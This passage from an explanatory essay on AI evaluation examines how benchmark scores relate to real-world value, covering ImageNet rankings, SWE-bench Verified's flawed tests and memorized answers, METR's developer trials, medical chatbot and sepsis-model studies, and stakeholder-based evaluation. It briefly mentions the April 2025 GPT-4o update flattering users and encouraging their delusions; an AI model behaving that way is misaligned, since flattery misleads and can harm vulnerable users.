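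Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, went from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance can't explain drops this large, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Yet the rankings hardly changed. AlexNet stayed in 64th place, and the former leader slipped to third, behind a model that had been fourth and now had the same rounded score.

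An obvious explanation for the fall is that researchers had tuned their models to the old test images. Later models would then have had the most tuning, and their gains should have shrunk on new images. Recht and colleagues found the reverse. Their results fit the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percentage points. A model with 70% on the old test would get about 57.5% on the new one, and a model with 80% would get 68.6%, so a ten-point lead grew to eleven. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

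If both systems lost 11 points on the furniture shop's emails next year, System A would score 79% and System B 78%. A manager who used the benchmark only to choose between them would make the same choice, but a head of support who had relied on the 85% pass mark would find that neither system passed.

Mistakes in the two uses also affect different people. Koyejo notes that an engineer who follows a bad compass usually wastes some of her own company's time, while a bad certificate often harms people who had no part in the test. A company can try a model on its own staff before committing to it, which a regulator can't easily do. Developers also optimise for whatever threshold a regulator writes into a rule. Koyejo says that certificates exist for medical devices and in aviation, but that nobody has yet built a general one for AI systems that can do almost anything.

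He thinks much of the argument about benchmarks comes from people defending one use while others attack the other. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) compare tests of "general" ability to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the world. Its rooms are finite and rather arbitrary, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. This is a strong objection to treating such a test as a certificate of general ability, but a much weaker one to using it to compare two image classifiers. Raji and colleagues don't deny that benchmarks are useful.

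Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, refine the distinction by asking what else must be true for a score to support a particular claim. Their cases are ImageNet as a measure of engineering progress, WeatherBench as a test of forecasts for policymakers, and the Fragile Families Challenge, which researchers used to study how well anyone can predict events in people's lives. The conclusion in the last case concerns human lives as much as the models, so ranking the models wouldn't be enough to support it.

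### How far rankings can be trusted

Moritz Hardt, who studied multi-task benchmarks with Zhang, has made the fullest case for treating benchmarks as a compass. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised researchers to lock test sets away, but researchers put them on the internet, and the field still progressed. Hardt attributes this to model rankings, which he says carry over from one dataset to another even though accuracies don't. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to match ImageNet in size and otherwise differ from it as much as possible. They trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch and got the same ranking as on ImageNet. Hardt's book of the same title treats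 rankings, rather than measurements of individual models, as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

Hardt is less confident about benchmark rankings of language models. Developers train these models on huge amounts of web text, so a worse model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same practice on the task before testing it. His work with Zhang showed that adding a weak model can also change rankings that combine many tasks. Researchers increasingly use AI judges, which tend to favour their own answers. Statistical corrections help, but when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction gives at most the precision of twice as many human labels.

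Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarises his current view, which is that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but not beyond repair. Koyejo is similarly cautious about the ImageNet result, which he treats as proof that rankings can survive a harder test, but not that they always will. He also cites a 2026 study in which close to half of widely used benchmarks were saturated, meaning that they no longer separated the leading models and so were not useful even as a rough guide.

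Sometimes an evaluation shows that a model has improved but not how capable it is. METR estimates how long a software task a model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice the previous leader's, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit. An engineer could reasonably conclude from this result that the new model was better, but it would be of little help to a manager deciding whether to give the model a week-long project without supervision.

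Even a perfectly stable ranking may order models by something of little value to customers, such as how much money each model saves a shop on refunds.

### Which typologies give a warning in advance

One way to test a typology is to classify past evaluations that turned out badly, using only what people could have known beforehand, and check whether the eventual fault could have been predicted from the type. A vague warning shouldn't count, because in hindsight it is too easy to match one to whatever went wrong.

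Classifying evaluations by the source of their criteria explains the GPT-4o update of April 2025 well. OpenAI relied heavily on users' reactions, so that part of its evaluation was client-oriented. Before the release, a manager could have listed what client-oriented evaluation misses, including faults that users can't see, such as flattery that encourages someone's delusions.

The same typology does not explain what went wrong with the American software for selecting patients, which used cost to represent need. Vedung's and Hansen's models concern where criteria come from, not whether an indicator matches its criterion, so they can reveal a likely goal gap but not a measurement gap. Koyejo's distinction explains this case better, because a hospital that asked for certificate-grade evidence would have wanted to know whether the risk score tracked illness. Comparing the two later exposed the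 bias.

Stufflebeam and Webster's groups are mostly useful for classifying evaluations after the fact. "Public relations" fairly describes Meta's Llama 4 results on Arena, but outsiders could apply the label only once they knew about the 27 private versions. Identifying pseudo-evaluation requires knowledge of motives and withheld information, which the people involved rarely disclose. The typology does support a modest prediction that if a leaderboard lets companies hide their worse results, some of them will. The label "quasi-evaluation" can also remind a buyer in advance that nobody has yet judged the model's value, though it doesn't show what is wrong.

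The names of the six paradigms predict less than the features behind them. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on real users, which would place that test near the real-world impact paradigm. That classification might have reassured people, but it doesn't indicate whether a test reports averages or extremes, which is one of the features Burden and colleagues recorded. Anyone who knew that the furniture benchmark averaged results over all its emails could have predicted, before the first test, that a system might win despite poor results on defect reports.

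For someone choosing a benchmark, the most useful things to establish first are where its criteria came from and what decision it has to support. Neither shows how likely the criteria are to miss something important. A bank's clients, for example, may want exactly what other bankers want, in which case a peer review will miss nothing important.

### The objection that real evaluations mix types

Few evaluations fit a single type. OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations by their economic weight but had professional peers grade the work. AILuminate tests safety with fixed prompts, as a benchmark does, but its hazard list came from a group of stakeholders and its grades resemble accreditation. Programme evaluators accept such combinations. Mavrot and colleagues cite a 1978 list of sources for criteria, including scientific literature, past and foreign evidence, stakeholders and the people a policy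 targets, and evaluators can draw on several at once.

The objection is serious because assigning a benchmark to several types can make the typology less useful for prediction. If AILuminate belongs to four types, a defender of the typology can respond to any failure by picking the type whose weakness matches it and claiming to have foreseen it.

Burden and colleagues report that leading developers commonly combine benchmarks with safety evals, and those combinations affect far more people than a typical research paper does. Mixtures are rare among the papers in their survey. The survey's percentages imply about 126 papers, and the counts for the six paradigms add up to 132, so at most six papers belong to more than one paradigm. But research papers usually pursue one question, so this count doesn't show that mixtures are rare elsewhere.

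Classifying each part of an evaluation gives more specific predictions than putting a single label on the whole. Every criterion has a source and every test has a method, and neither changes once the results are in. An evaluation that mixes approaches misses a problem only if all of its parts miss it. AILuminate's developers consulted widely about hazards, which should have reduced the number of missing categories. But every test in its first version used a single message, so all 12 categories miss harm that builds up over a conversation, and adding a thirteenth category of single-message tests wouldn't fix this.

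The reply holds only if someone looks at the component scores separately. Suppose a company gives equal weight to users' ratings, experts' grades and cost, each scored from 0 to 1. After an update, the experts find a dangerous fault and lower their grade from 0.9 to 0.3, but the other two scores each rise by 0.3, so the average stays the same. OpenAI's managers discounted their expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o in a similar way.

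## Where high scores did and did not become value: programming and medicine

Some of the best evidence on whether high scores become value comes from programming and medicine, where researchers have compared scores with what happened when people used the systems. When a high score brings no benefit, the cause may be a measurement gap, a goal gap or a change of setting. In a change of setting, the score is accurate and the goal is worth reaching, but the people, data or working conditions differ from those in the test.

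### How SWE-bench Verified scores a fix

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as an issue, a report of a fault or missing feature, that a human programmer later resolved. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the benchmark is meant to evaluate models' ability to solve real-world software engineering issues.

One issue concerned Django, software for building websites, which searched its database for a user even when nobody had entered a username. A model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the repair, and writes a change to the code. The changed code then goes through automated tests that the model hasn't seen, and the model gets credit only if every test passes. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The rest already passed on the old code, and should still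 pass if the model hasn't broken anything else.

OpenAI published this set in August 2024 as a cleaner version of the original SWE-bench, which included some problems that nobody could have solved from the description. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Scores on those 500 became a standard part of new-model announcements.

### Why OpenAI abandoned it

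In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so it was unclear whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. The company had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

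They found serious flaws in 82 of these 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the fix. For example, the tests for one problem called a function named "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the model had not been asked to do. One issue described a single mistake in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

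The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full 500. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, barely above the best model's score. The true ceiling could be a little lower, since the engineers didn't review the problems that o3 solved reliably.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. The projects are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced details of the issue and the human programmer's fix word for word. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a complete fix after a short hint. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model had memorized,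 so these examples don't establish how much memorization raised their scores.

Flawed tests lower the score by rejecting good fixes, while memorization raises it by letting a model pass tests that it should fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the issue did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore mean better programming or better recall.

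OpenAI had a commercial reason to drop the benchmark, since Anthropic's models had led on it for most of its history. But the flawed tests are public, so anyone can check them, and Epoch AI also labels the benchmark flawed. Testers could have exposed this measurement gap by reviewing a sample of the rejected fixes and by giving models newly written problems of the same kind. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, on which its questioning found fewer and milder signs of memorization.

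### Whether maintainers would accept the fixes

A fix that passes the tests still has to satisfy the project's maintainers, who decide which changes become part of the software. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes addressing 95 of its issues. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, without being told which changes were which.

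The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. Some of the rejections were probably disagreements over style, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would therefore get 50%. Even after this generous adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 points below the benchmark scores, compared with 35 points without it, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

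METR tested whether the maintainers were just being fussy about finishing touches by counting a change as good enough if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the models' results hardly improved.

METR also converted the results into time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

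| Model | Time horizon by automatic tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The best model by the tests was also the best by the maintainers' decisions, so the benchmark had some value as what Koyejo calls a compass. But it would have misled a project choosing between GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 came second on the tests but tied for last in the decisions of the maintainers, who found its code quality much worse than that of the Anthropic models. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length, so the order of the middle models may be partly due to chance, but the overall drop is much too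 large to explain that way.

Maintainers rejected changes for reasons that point to two kinds of gap. Some changes passed the tests without fixing the fault, or broke other code. Counting these as successes is a measurement gap, because the benchmark claims to measure whether a model can resolve issues. Other changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. If the goal is only to remove the fault, the score correctly counts these as successes. The problem is then a goal gap, because the maintainers will have to read and repair that code for years. Using acceptance by a maintainer as the single criterion would have revealed both gaps.

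METR and OpenAI counted different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about flawed tests. METR counted good fixes that failed the tests, while OpenAI counted tests that could fail a good fix. A bad fix for a badly tested problem therefore appears only in OpenAI's count. METR's maintainers reviewed AI changes that the tests had rejected and found a valid one for only one issue out of 27, though the sample was small and not random.

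The study probably understates what the models could achieve with help. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after the maintainer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and several generations have followed.

### Whether programmers work faster

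Companies that buy coding tools mostly hope to get more work out of their programmers. METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial with 16 experienced developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

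Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing requests, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Their projects were on average ten years old and more than a million lines long, and a developer with five years' experience of such a project knows many things that nobody has written down. METR thought AI might well speed up people working on new projects or unfamiliar code.

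At the time, the best models could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified. That score did not predict the trial's result, mainly because the setting was different. The benchmark tests a model working alone on small repairs, which averaged about 17 lines of code in METR's sample. In the trial, a model worked with an expert who could often have done the job without it. The difference showed up when the criterion was the time taken to finish the work, including time spent checking.

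METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In METR (2026), an update from February, it reported these results alongside the first trial's:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
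| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, so chance alone could explain either saving. METR also considers the data unreliable, mostly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts three of them to half an hour and makes no difference to the other seven, so it saves 4.5 hours out of 20, or 22.5%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial will find no saving. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have made people more selective. Those who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any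 one task had taken.

The first trial may have had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also found later models such as Claude Opus 4 far better at working with little guidance, and thought it would be a mistake to cite the slowdown three months later. That view has held up well, because the 19% slowdown was measured with tools that nobody at the frontier uses any more.

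Surveys give much higher figures. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. The gap makes sense because people use fast tools for work they would otherwise have skipped. But respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, about when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. Both results could be true, since the two groups were different people doing different work, but the trial's participants had thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. METR's staff, who know about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

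### Chatbots that know the diagnosis

Medical exams have played roughly the same role for health chatbots as SWE-bench Verified did for coding models, and leading models had nearly perfect scores on them by 2024. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, worked with Payne and other colleagues at Oxford to test whether this knowledge reaches the public. In their study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), 1,298 people in the UK each read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden and very severe headache at the cinema.

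Participants had to name the conditions they suspected and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Each participant was randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members used whatever they normally would, usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

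Given the full text of the scenarios, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better than the chatbot users, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. People with a chatbot chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

The conversations show two separate losses:

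| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chatbot alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The first problem was that participants often gave the chatbots incomplete information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out important symptoms, and the participant mentioned more later in only seven of those 16. The chatbots also sometimes gave inconsistent advice. Two people described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

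The second loss happened between the conversation and the participant's answer. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions on average, about a third of them right, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. The scoring may exaggerate this loss somewhat, because an answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition. That rule favors longer lists, and participants listed 1.33 conditions on average.

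The researchers picked 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The chatbots' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the chatbots, and in several cases a score above 80% went with a success rate below 20% among users. Replacing the participants with a second language model that played the patient didn't predict people's results much better. These simulated patients were better than real people at naming conditions (60.7%), and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

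MedQA may be a sound test of medical knowledge. The problem arose when the setting changed from a complete written case to a worried person who doesn't know which symptoms matter. Checking whether people chose the right action exposed this problem. In this study, that criterion would have raised doubts even before any members of the public took part, because the chatbots alone got the action right only 56.3% of the time. The 94.9% accuracy figure is for naming the illness, but someone with a brain haemorrhage mainly needs to know that they should call an ambulance.

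The participants weren't ill, and real fear might make people describe their symptoms either more or less carefully. The trial ran between August and October 2024, so the models it tested are now very old.

### Tests of newer health chatbots

Newer models have been tested many times, but the tests below leave out the human user. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and developed it alongside HealthBench, its own benchmark for health AI, according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. For that study, researchers wrote 60 cases and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or sex. The system rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, according to a summary from the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Some of these cases involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within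 days.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that part of this failure came from the exam-like format of the questions. The researchers gave five newer models 17 scenarios, both in that format and as ordinary patient messages. With ordinary messages, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 71.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 61.8% to 72.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. This was only a partial replication, with different cases, but it suggests that a change of setting can make a model look worse than it is as well as better.

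*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers a more recent model, GPT-5.5. Of the three models tested on patients' questions about breathing problems, it gave the highest share of acceptable answers and the best advice about urgency. All three still made some major safety errors, mostly in severe cases.

Stronger models should help with the first loss in the Oxford trial, since they can ask about symptoms the user hasn't mentioned. But testing a model alone can't show whether people will follow its advice. One of the Oxford researchers says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. That may be right, but confirming it would require a trial of current models with real users.

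### Better records, same recovery

Clinicians should find it easier than patients to use a chatbot's knowledge, because they know which symptoms matter. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested this at 16 clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of training and do much of the work of doctors there, to work with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o. The assistant read the officers' notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. It cost four cents per patient.

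Experts who reviewed 2,000 records preferred those from the officers who had the assistant. The odds that a record contained an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times higher with the assistant. The same qualities would probably have scored well on a benchmark of medical reasoning.

The trial's main criterion was whether treatment failed within 14 days, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without it. The two groups were unevenly spread across clinics, with one clinic treating 1,088 patients with the assistant and only 401 without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated an effect between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more. The assistant may have helped a little, but the trial could not establish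 that it did. The researchers had planned for failures to fall by half, which was ambitious because most patients at such clinics get better anyway.

Good records are an indicator of good care, but this trial shows that records can improve substantially without a detectable change in care. The improvement may be partly cosmetic, because officers could copy the assistant's suggestions into their notes. Another reason for the gap is that officers often didn't follow the advice. Experts judged 91.8% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings to be safe and appropriate, but the officers followed only 19.5% in full and ignored 23.2%. A test of the advice alone would have given the assistant a high score without measuring whether officers used it.

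The assistant did reduce spending on antibiotics by about 15 cents per patient, more than the model cost to run. A health ministry with a tight budget could reasonably care about that saving, although the figure excludes the cost of building and maintaining the system.

### Epic's sepsis warnings

In an older case involving a simpler kind of AI, Epic, which supplies medical records software to many American hospitals, offered a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the illness than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

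*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert level studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so there were about seven false alarms for each correct one. The model was supposed to help patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, but it caught only 183 of them.

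Some of the shortfall may come from the change of setting, since hospitals differ in their patients and record-keeping. But timing seems to have mattered more. In a 2024 study at the same university, Kamran and colleagues found that Epic's model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure dropped to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model was apparently relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

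The announced goal was early warning, but a score that includes late predictions also counts those that tell doctors what they already know. Counting only the patients whom the model flagged before anyone had begun to treat them would have exposed this measurement gap. Epic released a revised version in 2022, so these figures describe the old model.

### Mammograms in Sweden

In a Swedish trial of AI for breast cancer screening, the researchers chose from the beginning criteria that mattered to patients and staff. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which AI first rated each image for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks to help them.

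The trial's main criterion was the number of interval cancers rather than the number of cancers found at screening, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding these leads to needless treatment. Interval cancers appear between one screening and the next in women who had been told that all was well. Many of them are fast-growing or were missed at screening.

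Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *The Lancet*. Women screened with AI had 12% fewer interval cancers, 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76 without AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI was not more than 20% worse, and it did. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard procedure, and caused no more false alarms. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do, according to interim results reported by ecancer. That reduction alone would give a hospital short of radiologists good reason to adopt AI, provided that patients did no worse.

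The researchers studied one AI product in one country, with experienced radiologists. Interval cancers are also only a stand-in for deaths, which take many more years to count. A hospital elsewhere should check the results on its own patients, as the sepsis case suggests. But the trial measured the procedure that hospitals would use, including what radiologists did with the AI's ratings, so any measurement gap or change of setting is probably small for Swedish screening.

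### How well earlier scores predicted the results

The Swedish trial's success did not surprise people who had followed the benchmark results. In a 2019 comparison by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, an earlier version of the same AI product read 2,652 old mammograms and had an AUC of 0.840, slightly better than the average of 0.814 for 101 radiologists. This is decent evidence that a benchmark score can predict usefulness. The hospitals could not have used the score to predict how much work the AI would save, because that depended on how they divided the reading between AI and staff.

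The programming evidence also suggests that benchmark scores have some predictive value. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 50% to 81%, while METR's estimates for the developers who took part in both trials went from a slowdown to a probable speedup. The benchmark was flawed, but a prediction based on its upward trend would have been right about the direction. This is weaker evidence than the mammography result, since a developer's AI budget would have predicted the speedup about as well. Almost everything about AI improved that year, including the software around the models and people's skill in using it.

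The exam scores in the Oxford trial had no such value, although MedQA is a respectable test and the mammogram comparison used only old images. The most likely reason is that the mammogram comparison included more of the real job. An AI that rates a mammogram in a hospital does almost exactly what it did in the comparison, and a trained radiologist receives the result. A chatbot answering an exam question does not have to find out what is wrong with a patient or persuade them to go to hospital.

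## Procedures for choosing criteria with stakeholders

Programme evaluators who want to know what to measure often start with a needs assessment, in which they find out whom a programme affects and what those people need. Jane Davidson made this the first of several steps, which Mavrot and colleagues summarise. The railway that wants to buy hiring software could follow them like this:

1. List the people the software affects and their needs. Passengers need competent controllers, and applicants need a fair hearing. These needs become the criteria for judging outcomes.
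2. Draw a simple logic model linking the software to the needs. The software ranks applicants, recruiters interview the best ones, and the railway hires better controllers.
3. Add criteria that rest on other values, such as the law against discrimination.
4. Look for gaps under the headings of process, outcomes and costs. The railway might notice that it has forgotten the recruiters' time.
5. Organise the list, for example by putting the legal requirements first.

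Evaluators disagree about who should choose the criteria. Scriven thought the evaluator should collect the relevant values and derive the criteria from them, while Stufflebeam involved stakeholders directly. Stake asked staff and sometimes recipients for help, but believed evaluators occasionally know the relevant criteria better than anyone else.

Many evaluators don't explain their choice of criteria. Mavrot and colleagues conclude from their 179 sources that evaluators often take criteria for granted. More than three quarters of the 34 articles on social services did not explicitly define their criteria. Heuer had found in 2017 that only about a third of evaluation reports for the Swiss federal authorities based an overall judgement on all the criteria they disclosed. AI researchers can borrow a sensible procedure from the older discipline of evaluation, but evaluators themselves don't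 often follow it.

### SCU-GenEval

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose a procedure for generative AI called Stakeholder-Centered Utility Evaluation, or SCU-GenEval. They start from 28 cases in education, software, healthcare and law in which, they argue, good scores hid poor results. They blame three types of failure:

| Failure | What evaluators do wrong | Example |
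|---|---|---|
| Proxy displacement | Treat a convenient metric as the thing they care about | About 40% of the code completions from GitHub's Copilot contained a known type of security flaw, which pass rates did not reveal |
| Temporal collapse | Take a short-term result for a lasting one | Mental-health chatbots reduced symptoms within two to three weeks, but the evidence of longer benefit is weak |
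| Distributional concealment | Report an average that hides harm to some group | A tenant-screening score allegedly ignored housing vouchers, which cover about 73% of the rent on average, and rated Black and Hispanic applicants lower |

Proxy displacement occurs when a score doesn't accurately measure its announced goal. The other two failures can occur even when the score is accurate, as the loneliness ratings of the university's AI assistant were.

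Mondal and Bhardwaj selected their cases to show failure, so the list can't show how often good scores mislead. The Swedish mammography trial, for instance, would not have qualified. Some entries aren't documented failures. One is an inference from memory experiments that AI summaries "plausibly" weaken learning, and another is only a claim that doctors may trust AI advice too much. The summary of the three types includes only 20 of the 28 cases and lists the American patient-selection software under two headings. The types are still useful as a checklist.

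As a remedy, Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to measure utility, which they define as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal because of using an AI system. For a stakeholder u with goal G in setting D at time t, they describe this ability, or capability, with several indicators:

C(u, G, D, t) = (I₁, I₂, …, I_K)

Utility is then the difference

U = C_after − C_before

The result is a vector of changes, one for each indicator. One indicator might be the number of faults an engineer fixes with the AI, and another the number she fixes without it.

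The measured effect of an assistant depends on what counts as "before". Suppose a junior engineer can fix 50% of faults on her own when she first gets a coding assistant. Six months later she fixes 70% with it but only 40% without it. Compared with her starting point, she has gained 20 percentage points with the assistant and lost 10 without it. Mondal and Bhardwaj also allow a comparison with what she can now do unaided, which gives a gain of 30 points. That gain is larger because her own skills have declined, so it would be a poor way to detect the decline.

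Using the starting point as the baseline also has a weakness, because a junior engineer would normally improve in six months without the assistant. She might have reached 60%, in which case the assistant has reduced her skill by 20 points instead of 10. An evaluator needs a comparison group to estimate that improvement. The framework does call for comparing people working alone, the AI working alone, and the two together.

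### The DevAssist example

Mondal and Bhardwaj illustrate their four stages with an invented company deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant called DevAssist. The vendor reports that tickets close 32% faster and that DevAssist scores 89% on pass@k, the share of programming problems for which at least one of k attempts passes the tests. These are the usual kinds of evidence, and based on them the company would buy DevAssist.

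| Stage | Question | In the DevAssist example |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders and goals | Whom does the system affect, and what are they trying to do? | Senior, junior and security engineers, managers, and the end users of the company's software |
| Constructs and indicators | What should improve for each group, and what would show it? | Speed, acquisition of skills, security, collaboration and users' trust |
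| Mechanisms | How might the AI raise or lower these over time? | Engineers may lose skills they no longer practise, or trust the AI's suggestions too readily |
| Measurement | How much has changed, for whom and for how long? | +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review |

The numbers in the last row are illustrative rather than measured, and Mondal and Bhardwaj don't define their scale. But the example shows why an evaluator should report groups separately. If the company had 3,500 senior engineers, 1,000 juniors and 500 security engineers, the average would be +0.17, and a manager who saw only the average would still buy DevAssist. With the separate figures, she might give it to the senior engineers first and add security checks. The average also leaves out the end users, who bear much of the risk from insecure code.

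Each group's figure is a weighted sum of several changes, so different weights could turn a gain into a loss. Mondal and Bhardwaj recognise this and treat the single figure as a convenience for reporting.

The framework's definition of utility suits some cases better than others. Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division, so a loss of unaided skill matters only if someone will need the skill. The definition also concerns changes that result from interacting with the system. A tenant whom a landlord rejects because of a screening score has never interacted with the system that produced it, though the framework's first stage could still list her as a stakeholder.

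Mondal and Bhardwaj invented DevAssist's stakeholders and their goals. The framework's main shortcoming is that it gives little practical guidance on how to ask real people about their goals or what to do when they disagree. People who have built benchmarks with stakeholders had to deal with both questions.

### Criteria written by doctors

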